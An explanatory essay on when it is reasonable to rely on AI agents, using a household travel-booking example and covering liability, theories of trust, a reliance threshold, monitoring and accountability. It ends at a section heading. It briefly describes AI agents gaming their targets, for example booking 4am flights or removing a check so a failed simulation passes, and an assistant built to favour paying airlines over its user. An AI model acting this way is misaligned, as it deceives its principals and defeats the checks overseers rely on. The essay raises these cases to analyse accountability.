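# Accountability, monitoring and revocation as grounds for trusting AI agents

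## AI agents and what delegating to them involves

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools, accounts or messages. Companies use agents to write software and answer customers, and some individuals let them shop, make bookings and handle correspondence. Often nobody approves the individual steps. The person or organisation an agent acts for is its principal. A principal who leaves an agent to carry out a task relies on it, which means acting on the expectation that it will perform as needed. Whether that is reasonable depends on how well the agent works and on the arrangements around it, such as who answers for its mistakes and who can shut it off.

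### What separates an agent from a chatbot

There is no generally agreed definition of an agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), loosely defines agents as systems that plan and act with some independence, over multiple steps, towards a goal that a user has set. Most current agents are built around a language model, the same kind of program that runs a chatbot, and also have instructions and some memory. The important addition is tools, which let the model's output search a website, change a database or make a payment. The model produces a step, other software carries it out and returns the result, and the model produces the next step. This repeats until the task is finished or something stops it.

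A chatbot asked for the cheapest flight may get it wrong, but a person still has to buy the ticket, whereas an agent can buy it. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* that chatbots often cause harm when a human acts on their output, while agents can cause it directly. To be included in their index of 30 widely used products, an agent must meet four criteria. It must do most of a task independently, returning to its principal only for critical decisions. It must break a broad goal into parts, which in practice means making at least three tool calls without help. It must be able to change things on a computer and choose its own tools. Finally, it must handle vague instructions across different kinds of task.

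Estimates of how many people use AI agents depend heavily on the definition. *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them* (Rijo, 2026) reports a survey of 7,675 people in which 8% of US adults used agentic AI. According to The Paypers' *SEON survey on consumer trust in AI agents*, the fraud-prevention company SEON reported in October 2026 that 68% of US adults use an agent at least weekly for a personal task. These figures can't both be right about the same thing, and many of SEON's respondents probably had a chatbot in mind.

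Figures for companies are a little firmer. *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), defined agents for respondents before asking about them. Among respondents at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% reported scaling up agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller companies the share stayed at 22%. Uber is an example of how unevenly agents have spread. Its engineers run more than 30,000 agent tasks a day, according to Axios' *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (2026). But agents ordered only four Uber rides in the week of Halloween, one of the company's busiest, according to *Cztery kursy Ubera i znikomy ruch na Airbnb*, an article in the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita.

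Much delegation today happens inside companies, where an engineer launches an agent on the employer's own systems. Private individuals less often have agents that deal with strangers, and that case is harder.

### A household agent and the parties around it

Suppose a householder has an agent that can read the family's email, book travel and pay by card. The householder asks it to get four people to Lisbon in the school holidays for under $1,500, and to sell an old bicycle towards the cost. The agent finds the term dates in an email from the school, compares airlines, haggles over the bicycle with a buyer's agent, and pays for the tickets. *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Mateescu, 2026) describes a Microsoft feature, Copilot "Actions", that already takes requests to book restaurants, organise travel and buy tickets while the user does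 something else. For this convenience, the user has to give the agent access to personal information, accounts and payment details, along with permission to buy (National Law Review, *AI Agents Need More Than Curiosity*).

Several parties have a hand in what this agent does:

- The householder is the principal, and controls the goal, the spending limit and which accounts the agent can enter.
- The developer builds the model or the agent. These may be two companies, since nearly all the products that Staufer and colleagues examined run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models.
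- The deployer puts the agent to work and grants it access. Here that is mainly the company that offers the assistant to households, which selects its tools and sets the points at which it pauses for approval. The householder is a deployer too, in a small way, by handing over the inbox and the card.
- The platform supplies the software on which others build and run agents, including the connections to outside services.
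- Third parties are the people and businesses that the agent affects although they did not choose to use it: the airline, the bicycle's buyer, the friends whose messages sit in the inbox.

Sometimes one company fills most of these roles. OpenAI controls both the model and the surrounding software of its ChatGPT Agent, and can see how people use it. By contrast, HubSpot, which sells business software, lets customers build their own agents on OpenAI's models with a tool called Breeze. Staufer and colleagues call the result a joint product in which the platform cannot foresee every use and the customer cannot inspect the model. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) notes that IMDA has since revised its framework to separate the roles of platform providers from those of system providers and app developers.

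Third parties have the least control. The airline can refuse a booking on its own website, but it may not know that an agent is making it. For 21 of the 30 products, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosing by default that an agent is acting. Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity because Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, did not identify itself as an agent.

How much could go wrong with an agent depends on its action-space and its autonomy, which IMDA treats separately. Action-space is the range of things the agent may do, such as reading a calendar or writing to it. Autonomy is its freedom over when and how to act, from needing human approval for every step to having a human review the record afterwards. An agent with wide access is fairly safe if the householder reads and confirms each payment, and an unsupervised agent is fairly safe if it can only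 read train timetables. The risk is higher when an agent has both wide access and high autonomy, and some products are designed that way. In five of the 30 in the index, users could not easily intervene once the agent had started.

### What could go wrong, and who would lose

IMDA lists five kinds of harmful outcome, and the household agent could produce any of them. Under US law, the loss falls on a person or company rather than the agent. An agent has no money to pay damages, and according to a lawyers' overview on Mondaq, courts will probably refuse to treat AI agents as legal persons. Only the last column below is uncertain.

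| Kind of failure | In the household | Who loses first | Who might have to make it good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erroneous action | The agent books the wrong week | The householder, who pays to change the tickets | The developer or deployer, if the design was defective or the warnings inadequate |
| Unauthorised action | It spends $2,400 against a limit of $1,500 | The householder | Possibly nobody, if the airline had good reason to think the agent had authority |
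| Biased or unfair action | It turns down buyers because of their names | The rejected buyers | The householder or deployer, perhaps the developer |
| Data breach | It sends a seller a friend's private message | The friend, and the householder | Whoever failed to take reasonable care |
| Disruption of other systems | It floods a small hotel with provisional bookings | The hotel | The householder or deployer |

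AI agents make simple errors often enough to plan for. In a Visa simulation that Rzeczpospolita describes, 22 shopping agents had to buy a television, a laptop and a hair-styling device, and they made the right purchase 57% of the time.

Who pays for a mistaken purchase depends partly on whether the agent had authority to make it. A householder gives the agent actual authority by setting a limit or clicking "allow", and perhaps also by letting similar purchases through many times before. An agent has apparent authority when the principal's own conduct leads a third party to reasonably believe that the agent may act. According to Mondaq, it is unsettled how far these doctrines bind a consumer whose agent does the shopping. The Paypers reports that of the 885 people in SEON's survey who gave an opinion on a fraudulent transaction by an agent, 65% would hold the company behind the agent responsible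 and 14% would hold themselves responsible. The terms of service may nevertheless make the user responsible.

The householder at least weighed the convenience against the risk, but the rejected buyers, the friend and the hotel got no convenience, and nobody asked them whether they accepted the risk.

### Why delegating to a person usually works

Suppose the family hires a human travel agent. She could make every mistake in the table, and nobody would listen in on her calls, but most people would still think the arrangement sensible.

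Economists have long studied why delegation is useful and when it fails. According to *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), Jensen and Meckling described in 1976 how delegating saves the principal's attention but becomes risky when the delegate wants something different and is hard to monitor. Aghion and Tirole added in 1997 that the formal right to decide can be separate from real authority, which belongs to whoever controls the information. A householder who approves one of three itineraries has the formal say, but whoever narrowed two hundred flights down to three made most of the decision. A contract also can't cover every contingency, so it matters who may decide when something unforeseen happens.

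Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, hold that delegation in this sense assigns authority and responsibility along with the work, and so involves accountability for the outcome. Mateescu adds that the delegate's discretion is limited and that the principal can still supervise and revise. The human travel agent fits this description well. Her contract sets out what she owes the family. Her firm trained her, checks some of her work, may have to pay for her errors and can dismiss her. She also has a professional reputation to lose, and a court can hear a claim against her or the firm.

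Most of the time, none of these mechanisms is in use. DeBardeleben (2026) argues in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* that much of their value comes before anything has gone wrong, because people act differently when they know they may face consequences for misconduct. DeBardeleben grants that this pressure is often weak and not always fair. But it is present before each decision, and it explains why confidence in a doctor is partly confidence in the hospital and the profession.

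Very little of that applies to an AI agent. Its operators can retrain it, restrict its tools or switch it off, but DeBardeleben argues that none of these gives the agent a career or a reputation to protect. The consequences fall on the people and companies around it. Contracts and courts can still hold them accountable, which is much better than nothing, but a later lawsuit against the deployer does not stop the agent from overspending in the first place.

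*The Start Button Problem* (2025) raises a more basic objection, to the word "delegation" itself. A human delegate accepts a task and takes responsibility for carrying it out, whereas pressing a button to start a machine looks more like activation and doesn't transfer responsibility. Under the standard definition in US agency law, quoted by Mondaq, an agent must likewise consent to act for the principal. The objection seems right about responsibility, but an AI agent still receives the power a human delegate would have, even though it hasn't accepted the task as a human would. The household agent, for example, can charge the card and commit the family to a non-refundable fare.

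This problem gets worse with scale. A manager can supervise only so many people, and Tomašev and colleagues expect the same to be true of a human who oversees agents. Agents also pass work on to other agents, creating a delegation chain through which authority passes from a person to one agent and then to others. If each agent complies with any request that breaks no explicit rule, a small misunderstanding at the start of the chain can reach the last agent uncorrected. The risk is greater for some tasks than for others. A drafted email does no harm until somebody sends it, but sending it can't be undone, and Tomašev and colleagues want much tighter limits on authority for irreversible acts.

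### Four conditions for relying on an agent

Contracts, employers, professional standing, courts and the threat of dismissal make it reasonable to rely on a person whom nobody watches. Which of these can people rebuild for an AI agent, and would the rebuilt version be enough? Four conditions cover most of what a replacement would have to supply:

1. Answerability: an identifiable person or organisation has to explain what the agent did and face consequences for it.
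2. Traceability: a record links the agent's acts to that person or organisation, and an outsider such as the airline can use it.
3. Monitoring: somebody, or some other system, observes what the agent does early enough to stop a failure or repair it.
4. Revocation: somebody can withdraw the agent's authority and access before they would otherwise end, and the withdrawal takes effect wherever the agent has access.

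Mateescu proposes a different list of five conditions for legitimate delegation to an agent: authorisation, bounded scope, oversight that the user can understand, the ability to contest what the agent does, and the preservation of the user's own skills. The two lists overlap considerably. Mateescu wants authorisation to be revocable, and preserving skills helps users monitor the agent, since someone who has not booked a trip in five years will be slow to notice a bad itinerary. But Mateescu's conditions protect the user, while the hotel with a calendar full of phantom bookings needs to know whose agent it is dealing with, whom to bill, and how to stop the bookings.

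## Trust, reliance and warrant

Answerability, traceability, monitoring and revocation can all make it safer to rely on an AI agent, but many philosophers would say that none of them gives anyone a reason to trust it. On the usual view, trust is reliance plus some further attitude, and these philosophers think that attitude makes sense only towards a person. Part of the dispute is about how to use the word "trust". The rest matters to the householder with the booking agent and to the hotel it deals with, because it affects what evidence they should ask for and whom they can blame.

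### What trust adds to reliance

Since Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), philosophers have used the example of Immanuel Kant's daily walk to distinguish trust from mere reliance. Kant supposedly walked so punctually that people in Königsberg could plan around it. They relied on him, but he had promised them nothing and would not have wronged anyone by staying at home. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (Hatherley, 2020) describes a burglar who has watched a homeowner leave at nine and return at seven every Monday for a month. His plan relies on her doing so again, but it would be odd to say that he trusts her to go out.

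Baier thought that to trust someone is to rely on their goodwill towards oneself, which is different from relying on their habits or fears. Karen Jones added in 1996 that the truster also expects the other person to be moved by the thought that someone is counting on them. A travel agent who rings a client at midnight about a cancelled flight because she doesn't want the family stranded fits this description.

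Relying on someone's goodwill is not enough for trust. Richard Holton pointed out in *Deciding to Trust, Coming to Believe* (1994) that a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting him. Holton instead distinguished trust from reliance by how people react when they are let down. Someone who trusts a friend is ready to feel betrayed if the friend lets them down, whereas someone who relies on a car is only disappointed when it won't start.

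Russell Hardin's *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002) bases trust on interest rather than goodwill. In Hardin's view, a person trusts someone when she believes that they take her interests into account because the interests are hers. He called this encapsulated interest. It doesn't require warmth, since a shopkeeper who wants a family's custom for the next twenty years has reason enough to look after them. Hatherley reports that Hardin would not, in the usual sense, trust a fully programmed automaton, even one that tried to discover and serve his interests, though he might rely on it heavily.

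In *Trust, Distrust and Commitment* (2014), Katherine Hawley argues that to trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet it. Distrust also involves believing that they have the commitment, but being unwilling to rely on them to meet it. Neither attitude fits where there is no commitment, as with Kant's walk. Hawley's account is the easiest of these to apply to companies, because we can find out what a company has promised without knowing its motives.

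Goodwill is a demanding condition for trust in people as well as machines. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, uses Potter's example of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The women can rely on him to treat them well, but they don't trust him, so he can't betray them. Contracts, courts and the threat of dismissal work in much the same way, giving people reason to rely on a human travel agent rather than to trust her. A family that picked her from a directory last week may give her its card details without what Baier would call trust.

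*Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) has a better word for the family's attitude, "confidence". People have confidence in someone when they know little about that person's motives but believe that professional norms, certificates and laws will constrain how that person behaves. Patients have it when they walk into a hospital where they know nobody. The four conditions could give users of AI agents much the same confidence, so using an agent is better compared to hiring a stranger than to asking a friend for a favour.

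### The argument that people can only rely on AI

The argument became prominent after 2019, when an expert group set up by the European Commission published guidelines for "trustworthy AI". Freiman (2022), in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense ‘Trustworthy AI’*, recounts that one of the group's own members, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, called the idea "conceptual nonsense". Ryan and Hatherley both defend that verdict, and their reasoning combines into five steps:

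1. To trust someone is to rely on them and to have some further attitude towards them.
2. The further attitude is either a belief about their motives, such as goodwill, or an expectation that they will meet an obligation and deserve blame if they don't.
3. An AI system has no goodwill towards anyone and no wish to serve anyone's interests.
4. An AI system cannot bear an obligation, and blaming it makes no sense.
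5. So people can rely on an AI system but cannot trust it.

Premise 1 is common ground. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi 2025) organises its survey of the field around it and calls the addition an "extra factor". Ryan breaks trust down further, into confidence, a belief in competence, vulnerability, the possibility of betrayal and a view about motive. He grants that the first three can be present when people deal with an AI system. They can feel confident about a self-driving car, believe that it drives well and be vulnerable to it.

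The argument depends mainly on premise 2. Some theorists, especially those influenced by economics, think that trust is just a favourable prediction. On that view, people could easily trust an AI system. Ryan replies that this is only reliance, since it would mean that the women trust their sexist employer. He also cites the philosopher Onora O'Neill's observation that people sometimes trust those with bad records, for instance when former enemies sign a peace treaty. These examples show that trust and favourable prediction can occur without each other, but not that only goodwill or obligation could account for the difference.

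Ryan supports premise 3 by arguing that nothing matters to an AI system, which can display the right emotion but can't be moved by the fact that someone is counting on it. He limited the argument to narrow AI, meaning systems for specific tasks, and described software that acts on criteria set by its designers. That description fits today's agents poorly, because they take on tasks their developers never foresaw, and Manzini and colleagues note that AI systems now learn from experience and don't need hand-written instructions for each task. But an agent can be versatile without being kind. It can write a considerate message about a delayed flight whether or not it cares about the traveller, so the message is poor evidence of goodwill.

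It would therefore be enough to assume that nobody has good grounds for believing that an AI agent cares about its principal. This weaker premise supports a weaker conclusion, that trust in the agent's goodwill would be unwarranted but perhaps not impossible.

To support premise 4, Hatherley imagines that an AI system misdiagnoses a patient, who dies. Blaming the system would be misguided, and people would instead hold its designers, the supervising clinician and the hospital responsible. Ryan discusses a harder case from Herman Tavani, in which a robot chauffeur refuses to run a red light even though Tavani's wife needs to get to hospital. Tavani says he would feel let down, but concedes that it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betrayal, because its programming left it no alternative. This reason is weaker than it seems, since many philosophers think that human choices have causes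 too. A stronger reason is that consequences fall on the people around an AI system, which DeBardeleben calls the accountability asymmetry.

Ryan also thinks that calling an AI system trustworthy does harm, because it makes it easier for the system's makers to pass their responsibility on to it. Freiman shares the worry and reports an argument by the computer scientist Joanna Bryson that a system's complexity and autonomy don't excuse its makers. Large institutions are also complex and autonomous, but many keep records of who did what and remain accountable. A software company can do the same. If its records show which people are responsible, Bryson sees no reason to trust the machine.

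How often the word "trust" misleads people is an empirical question. When SEON asked about a fraudulent transaction, most of those with an opinion blamed the company behind the agent, so they don't seem confused about whom to hold accountable. Freiman expects people to keep saying "trustworthy AI" whatever philosophers think.

### Trust in tools, companies and institutions

C. Thi Nguyen rejects premise 2. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022), he argues that people can literally trust ropes and the ground beneath their feet. On his account, to trust something is to rely on it without questioning whether it will do what is needed. A householder who has stopped opening the agent's itineraries trusts it in this sense. Such trust is useful because nobody could get much done while checking everything, but it leaves the householder very vulnerable if the agent gets worse. The account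 also implies that Kant's neighbours trusted him once they stopped wondering whether he would appear, which Baier's followers will take as a reason to reject it.

Philip Nickel's account stays closer to ordinary trust. As Durán and Pozzi summarise his view, people trust an AI system by giving it discretion over something they value. They not only predict that it will serve its purpose but also think that it ought to. This fits the household agent, since the family has given it discretion over the card and the calendar. When the agent fails, its designers get the blame. A critic can reply that the designers must then be the ones the family trusted.

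Margit Sutrop concludes that trust in present-day AI is trust in the people and institutions behind it. In Freiman's example, a pedestrian who trusts a bridge really trusts the people who built and maintain it. Ryan can accept this too. In his example, people who buy and sell on eBay rely on the website and its algorithms, but they trust the company to protect them from scams and deal with cheats. He leaves open whether they trust the company itself or the people who work there.

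This is probably the most useful way to talk about trust in AI agents, because it directs the householder's attention from the agent's pleasant manner to the company that sells it. Its practical limit is that several companies may be involved in providing one assistant, and people can hardly trust them without knowing who they are.

An account of trust should distinguish it from reliance, help explain why people cooperate, make sense of how they feel after a failure, and cover distrust as well. Accounts such as Baier's better explain cooperation between people, because trusting a friend can itself give her a reason to do what she is trusted to do, whereas a climber's trust doesn't make a rope hold better. Nguyen's account does better with tools, where it matters a great deal whether someone has stopped checking. To explain feelings of betrayal, its defenders can point to the shock of a violinist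 whose bow fails mid-concert. That explanation seems inadequate, because a downpour on a day forecast to be sunny is also a shock but not a betrayal.

The best argument for the broader accounts concerns distrust. If nobody can trust an AI system, then strictly speaking nobody can distrust it either. A person with doubts can only decline to rely on it, and often they don't have that choice. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a health insurer that uses a scoring system, certified by independent agencies, to estimate people's risk of illness and raise their premiums. A customer may still have good reason to distrust the system, because the insurer earns more if the system overestimates her risk, and because she can't see how it works. A follower of Baier can answer that the customer distrusts the insurer rather than the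 system. That accounts for her worry about the insurer's profits, but even if the insurer were perfectly honest, she still couldn't see how the system reached her score.

### When trust or reliance is warranted

People can trust or rely on an agent for bad reasons. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) uses the word "contract" for what someone trusts an AI system to do, and defines contractual trust as the belief that the system will uphold that contract. The contract is a specification and need not be a legal document. The household agent's contract might require it to find four seats in the school holidays, spend no more than $1,500, ask before paying for anything non-refundable, and leave private messages alone. Each term needs its own evidence, since a long record of finding cheap fares doesn't show whether the agent will leave private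 messages alone.

*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) describes trust as warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Suppose an update makes the household agent worse at keeping to a budget. A householder who reads the monthly statements will trust it less, while one whose trust comes from an advertisement or a friendly voice will trust it as much as before. Even if the agent is trustworthy today, the second householder is right to trust it only by luck, because they would have trusted a bad agent just as readily.

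*On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025) describes a further distinction philosophers make between justified and well-grounded trust. Trust is justified if it rests on good evidence, and well-grounded if it matches how trustworthy the other party really is. Someone who reads convincing but forged performance reports has justified trust that is not well-grounded, while someone who merely guesses correctly has well-grounded trust that is not justified. A principal needs both, which is one reason to care about who keeps an agent's records and whether they could alter them.

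Frequent use of an AI system is weak evidence that people trust it or that their trust is warranted. Baltes and colleagues criticise research that assumes programmers trust an AI assistant whenever they accept its code. Programmers may accept code because they are short of time, and many use these assistants while doubting their accuracy.

Manzini and colleagues, who all worked at Google or Google DeepMind, set out what a user would need evidence of. They require competence and alignment, which here means fit with the user's values and interests, and they require both from the assistant and from its developer. For the household agent, that gives four things to find out:

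| | Competence | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Does it get the dates right and stay within the limit? | Does it choose flights by the family's preferences? |
| Developer | Can the company test the agent properly and keep the family's data safe? | Does the company gain when the family gets a worse deal? |

The developer's incentives are easy to overlook. Manzini and colleagues describe a user who thinks of an assistant as a friend who is good at booking holidays, when it is designed to favour airlines and hotels that have paid for access to customers. Such an assistant could be very competent and might never book the wrong week or exceed a limit, yet the user could go for years without noticing that a better flight had been available.

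Manzini and colleagues want evidence at three levels. The first is the assistant's design, including tests before release and observation afterwards. The second is the developer's practices, such as using internal testers who work independently of the people building the product, and making public claims precise enough for someone to prove them false. The third is outside auditors and regulators, who have to examine the first two because the developer controls both and has a commercial interest in good results. Manzini and colleagues accept that all this evidence would indicate trustworthiness without proving it. They wrote before capable assistants of this kind were in wide use, and their scheme is a philosophical proposal that they had not tested on users.

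Both approaches focus mainly on the user. In the example from Paaßen and colleagues, the insurer could write a contract for its scoring system, verify every term and have warranted trust in it without addressing the customer's concerns. Similarly, a family's agent might hold rooms at ten hotels while it compares prices. Unless the agent's specification accounts for the hotels, it can meet that specification perfectly and still harm them.

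### How reliable an agent has to be

Evidence can tell a householder roughly how often an agent succeeds, but not whether that is often enough. The sociologist James Coleman, in *Foundations of Social Theory* (1990), treated the decision to trust as a bet. Let *p* be the probability that the other party comes through, *G* the gain if they do, and *L* the loss if they don't. Placing trust is worthwhile when the expected gain is larger than the expected loss:

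*pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*

Rearranging gives *p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*), which is the lowest success rate that a sensible person would accept.

Suppose that letting the agent book a trip saves the family $20 worth of time, and that a wrong booking costs them $400. Then *p* must exceed 400/420, or 95.2%. An agent that gets 19 bookings out of 20 right falls just short, since the expected gain is $19 and the expected loss is $20. Now suppose that free cancellation and a card limit cap the loss at $40. The threshold drops to 40/60, or 66.7%, and the same agent is well worth using, even though it is no more accurate than before.

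Capping the loss doesn't make every agent worth using. At the 57% success rate of the shopping agents in Visa's simulation, the family would lose money on average even with the cap. To come out ahead, they would need the loss from a bad booking to be below about $26.50. Safeguards also take time. If somebody spends $8 worth of time checking each booking, the gain shrinks to $12 and the loss grows to $48. The success rate needed to break even then rises from 66.7% to 80%, unless the check also catches some of the errors. If checking takes as long as booking the trip by hand, the family gains nothing by using the agent.

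The larger problem is that *L* covers only the family's losses. Some safeguards prevent a loss, but others only move it to someone else. For example, if the agent books a hotel room for the wrong week, the card company might refund the family all but $40 of the $400. The hotel has turned other guests away, so it would lose the other $360. With an agent that succeeds 80% of the time, the family gains an average of $8 per booking and the hotel loses an average of $72. Using the agent is therefore sensible for the family, even though it leaves the two together an average of $64 worse off per booking.

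Adding third parties' losses to *L* would put the threshold back at 95.2%. That would give the right answer about total costs, but it would not settle the hotel's complaint. The hotel wants its $360 back, and a large enough gain for the family could still outweigh that loss. If the family or the company behind the agent had to repay the hotel, whichever was liable would have to count the loss as its own.

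Coleman's condition also treats failure as a single event with a known loss. A householder can estimate the loss from booking the wrong flight, but it is much harder to estimate the loss when an agent forwards a private message to a stranger, and a refund cannot undo the disclosure. The success rate is also uncertain, because an agent that has booked hundreds of weekend trips without trouble may still do badly on a trip involving four people, two airlines and a school calendar.

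### Whether checking replaces trust

Much of what lowers the threshold is control, such as a limit, an approval step or the power to cancel. One objection is that control replaces trust rather than supporting it. Baltes and colleagues report that philosophers often tie trust to the absence of monitoring, on the grounds that someone who watches another closely can be disappointed but not betrayed. Nguyen holds that relying on something while constantly questioning whether it will work is closer to distrust. Ryan quotes O'Neill's remark that trust becomes redundant once an outcome is guaranteed, which implies that trust would be unnecessary if all four conditions held perfectly.

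Psychologists usually define trust in a way that avoids this result. An influential 1995 definition by Mayer and colleagues, quoted by Baltes and colleagues, describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". On this definition, a mother can trust the babysitter and still have a camera in the hall. The objection has more force when applied to what happens to their relationship if the babysitter finds the camera. Baltes and colleagues give the example of an employee who sees less goodwill in an employer because of constant monitoring.

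O'Neill's 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, are the best-known complaint of this kind. She argued that audits, targets and performance indicators, which were supposed to make professionals and public bodies more accountable, often pulled them away from their real work and towards whatever the auditors counted. These measures could also leave the public more suspicious. O'Neill still wanted accountability, but with less micromanagement and with informed, independent judgement of whether an institution was doing its job.

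There is no reason to think that reading an AI agent's log demoralizes it, but the point about targets does apply to AI agents. Manzini and colleagues mention specification gaming, in which an AI system satisfies the letter of its objective in a way its developers didn't intend. If a company judges its booking agent by the number of trips booked under budget, the agent may book flights at four in the morning. The people who supervise agents are also as likely as other professionals to neglect whatever nobody measures.

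The best reply to the objection is that the householder and the monitor don't have to be the same person. Airline passengers can board without questioning whether the engines are safe because mechanics and inspectors check them. Similarly, a householder might rely unquestioningly on a booking service whose staff monitor its agent all day, compare payments with the limit and reverse the bad ones. DeBardeleben calls confidence in such limits, review and reversibility "structural trust". It passes Nguyen's test for trust, and it can also pass Hawley's, because the arrangement includes people and companies that make commitments, even if the agent can't.

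This reply moves trust from the agent to whoever monitors it, who may be no more trustworthy. Manzini and colleagues cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a case in which a company appears to have betrayed its customers' trust. A company that monitors its own agent could likewise hide embarrassing results. An outside auditor helps, but then people have to trust the auditor, and at some point somebody relies on somebody else without checking. So control never quite removes the need for trust, but it can reduce how much people need and shift it to those in a better position to deserve it.

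The arrangement also has to exist, and Staufer and colleagues found products without an easy way to interrupt the agent. A householder who relaxes because they assume there is a stop button has the unquestioning attitude Nguyen describes, but no warrant for it. The hotel sees neither the log nor the controls, so even if the arrangement is good, the hotel has no grounds for confidence until someone shows it evidence.

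### What depends on the word

If trust requires goodwill or obligation, then nobody can trust today's AI agents, the term "trustworthy AI" is a mistake, and an agent that loses the family's money has not betrayed them. Someone who prefers Nguyen's definition of trust can reject these conclusions without disagreeing about any fact. The claim that monitoring drives out trust also depends on how trust is defined.

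Hatherley is also concerned that if AI systems take over doctors' judgement, patients could lose something they may value, a doctor who cares what happens to them, even if diagnoses improve. Renaming reliance as trust would not restore that relationship. The loss is probably small for most of the work that agents now do, since few people have a comparable relationship with, for example, whoever books their flights.

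The practical conclusions hold even if we replace "trust" with "reliance". Coleman's condition for trust doesn't mention goodwill, and it works as well for reliance. People who rely on an agent still need evidence that it is competent and that its developer isn't working against them. Third parties can still lose money because someone else relied on an agent. The disagreement over blame is also narrow. Ryan says that people can't trust an AI system and Nickel says that they can, but both would send the family to the company that made the agent after a bad booking.

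Reliance alone doesn't give anyone a right to complain when their expectations fail. If Kant had stayed in bed, his neighbours would have had no such right, however carefully they had studied his habits. Similarly, a hotel that accepts an agent's booking because such bookings have usually been good has a basis for predicting that this one will be good, but no claim on anybody if it isn't. To have a claim, the hotel needs a commitment from a person or company that can be held to it.

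## Accountability and whether an AI agent can bear it

Suppose the hotel gets a commitment and somebody breaks it. The hotel needs to be able to ask that person or company why its rooms stood empty, and they need to have something to lose if the answer is poor. A human travel agent can be accountable in this way, and so can the firm that employs her. If an AI agent can't be, the people around it have to make up for its lack of accountability.

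### What accountability consists of

People use the word "accountability" very loosely. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) mentions a review of 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations that found 113 different conceptions of it. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) gives a narrower definition, written with European public bodies in mind. Under this definition, an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

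Suppose the household agent books the Lisbon flights for the wrong week, and the family complains to the company that sells the assistant. The company is the actor and the family is the forum. The company has to explain how the agent got the dates wrong, not just send a form apology, and the family can ask follow-up questions, such as whether other customers have had the same trouble. If the explanation is poor, the family can cancel its subscription and write a damning review.

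Bovens argues that accountability requires the possibility of consequences, because without it the actor is only volunteering information. Some scholars disagree and say that explaining and debating are enough. The consequences can be informal and can come from someone other than the forum. An ombudsman, for example, often cannot punish anyone but can expose waste to a parliament that will press for changes.

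The hotel has less recourse than the family because it has no subscription to cancel, and the company may see no reason to answer its emails. Bovens allows for forums that did not assign the actor its task, such as courts and professional tribunals, and third parties like the hotel will mostly have to depend on these.

Engineers sometimes use "accountability" in a narrower sense. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) describes it as mechanisms to attribute and explain the decisions of humans and AI systems. A forum needs those mechanisms to hold anyone to account. But a company could attribute and explain every wrong booking perfectly and carry on as before if nobody were in a position to judge the explanation and act on it.

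### Responsibility, transparency and liability

It is easy to confuse accountability with its neighbours, and the wrong booking helps to separate them.

Responsibility can be forward-looking or backward-looking. The assistant company has a forward-looking responsibility to get the dates right, because that is part of its job. Backward-looking responsibility concerns who caused a failure. If the school put the wrong dates in its email, it helped to cause the wrong booking, though the family may hold only the company to account. Cranefield and Oren borrow an example from the political scientist Melvin Dubnick, in which two people marry after meeting on a bus because someone else didn't take the empty seat between them. That person is in a way responsible for the marriage, but nobody will ever ask them to explain it.

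Transparency means people can find out what happened. The family might be able to read the agent's entire log and still have no one who must reply to them. Bovens treats transparency as necessary for accountability but not sufficient, since publishing information doesn't oblige anyone to examine it.

Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty. An insurer could meet that duty by sending the family its $400 without anyone explaining anything, but most of what accountability requires would still be missing. Conversely, the terms of service might rule out compensation while a regulator still makes the company explain itself and change its product.

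Bovens also distinguishes accountability from control, which is broader. A $1,500 spending limit controls the agent without anyone having to justify anything. Of the four conditions for relying on an agent, monitoring and revocation are mostly control, while answerability and traceability let a forum hold someone to account.

### The accountability asymmetry

So far the actor has been a company. The accountability asymmetry that DeBardeleben, a researcher at Los Alamos National Laboratory, describes is that the company may be accountable while the AI system that chose the action is not. Set out in steps, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

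1. Delegating to people works partly because they foresee that misusing their authority could have consequences for them.
2. Current AI systems have no such stake in what happens to them afterwards.
3. Retraining an AI system or shutting it down is engineering feedback, which is different from a sanction.
4. So the restraint that accountability puts on a person before they act has to come, for an AI agent, from its surroundings.

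DeBardeleben's main example is an agent assigned to rescue a failed physics simulation. It could get the simulation to finish by loosening an accuracy setting or removing the check that had flagged the fault. A scientist who did this knowingly would be risking their career, but the agent would have met its target.

The claim about people is fairly safe because it is only that foreseen consequences help, but it covers fewer cases than one might think. Fear of dismissal gives a human travel agent a strong reason not to pocket a refund and some reason to double-check the term dates, but it can't stop her from making an honest slip. Many failures of household agents are more like the slip than the theft, and for those, comparing error rates may be enough. Fear can also make people worse at their jobs. Cranefield and Oren cite James March and Johan Olsen's observation that people who expect to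 answer for their decisions grow warier of change and take fewer risks.

### Whether an agent could have something to lose

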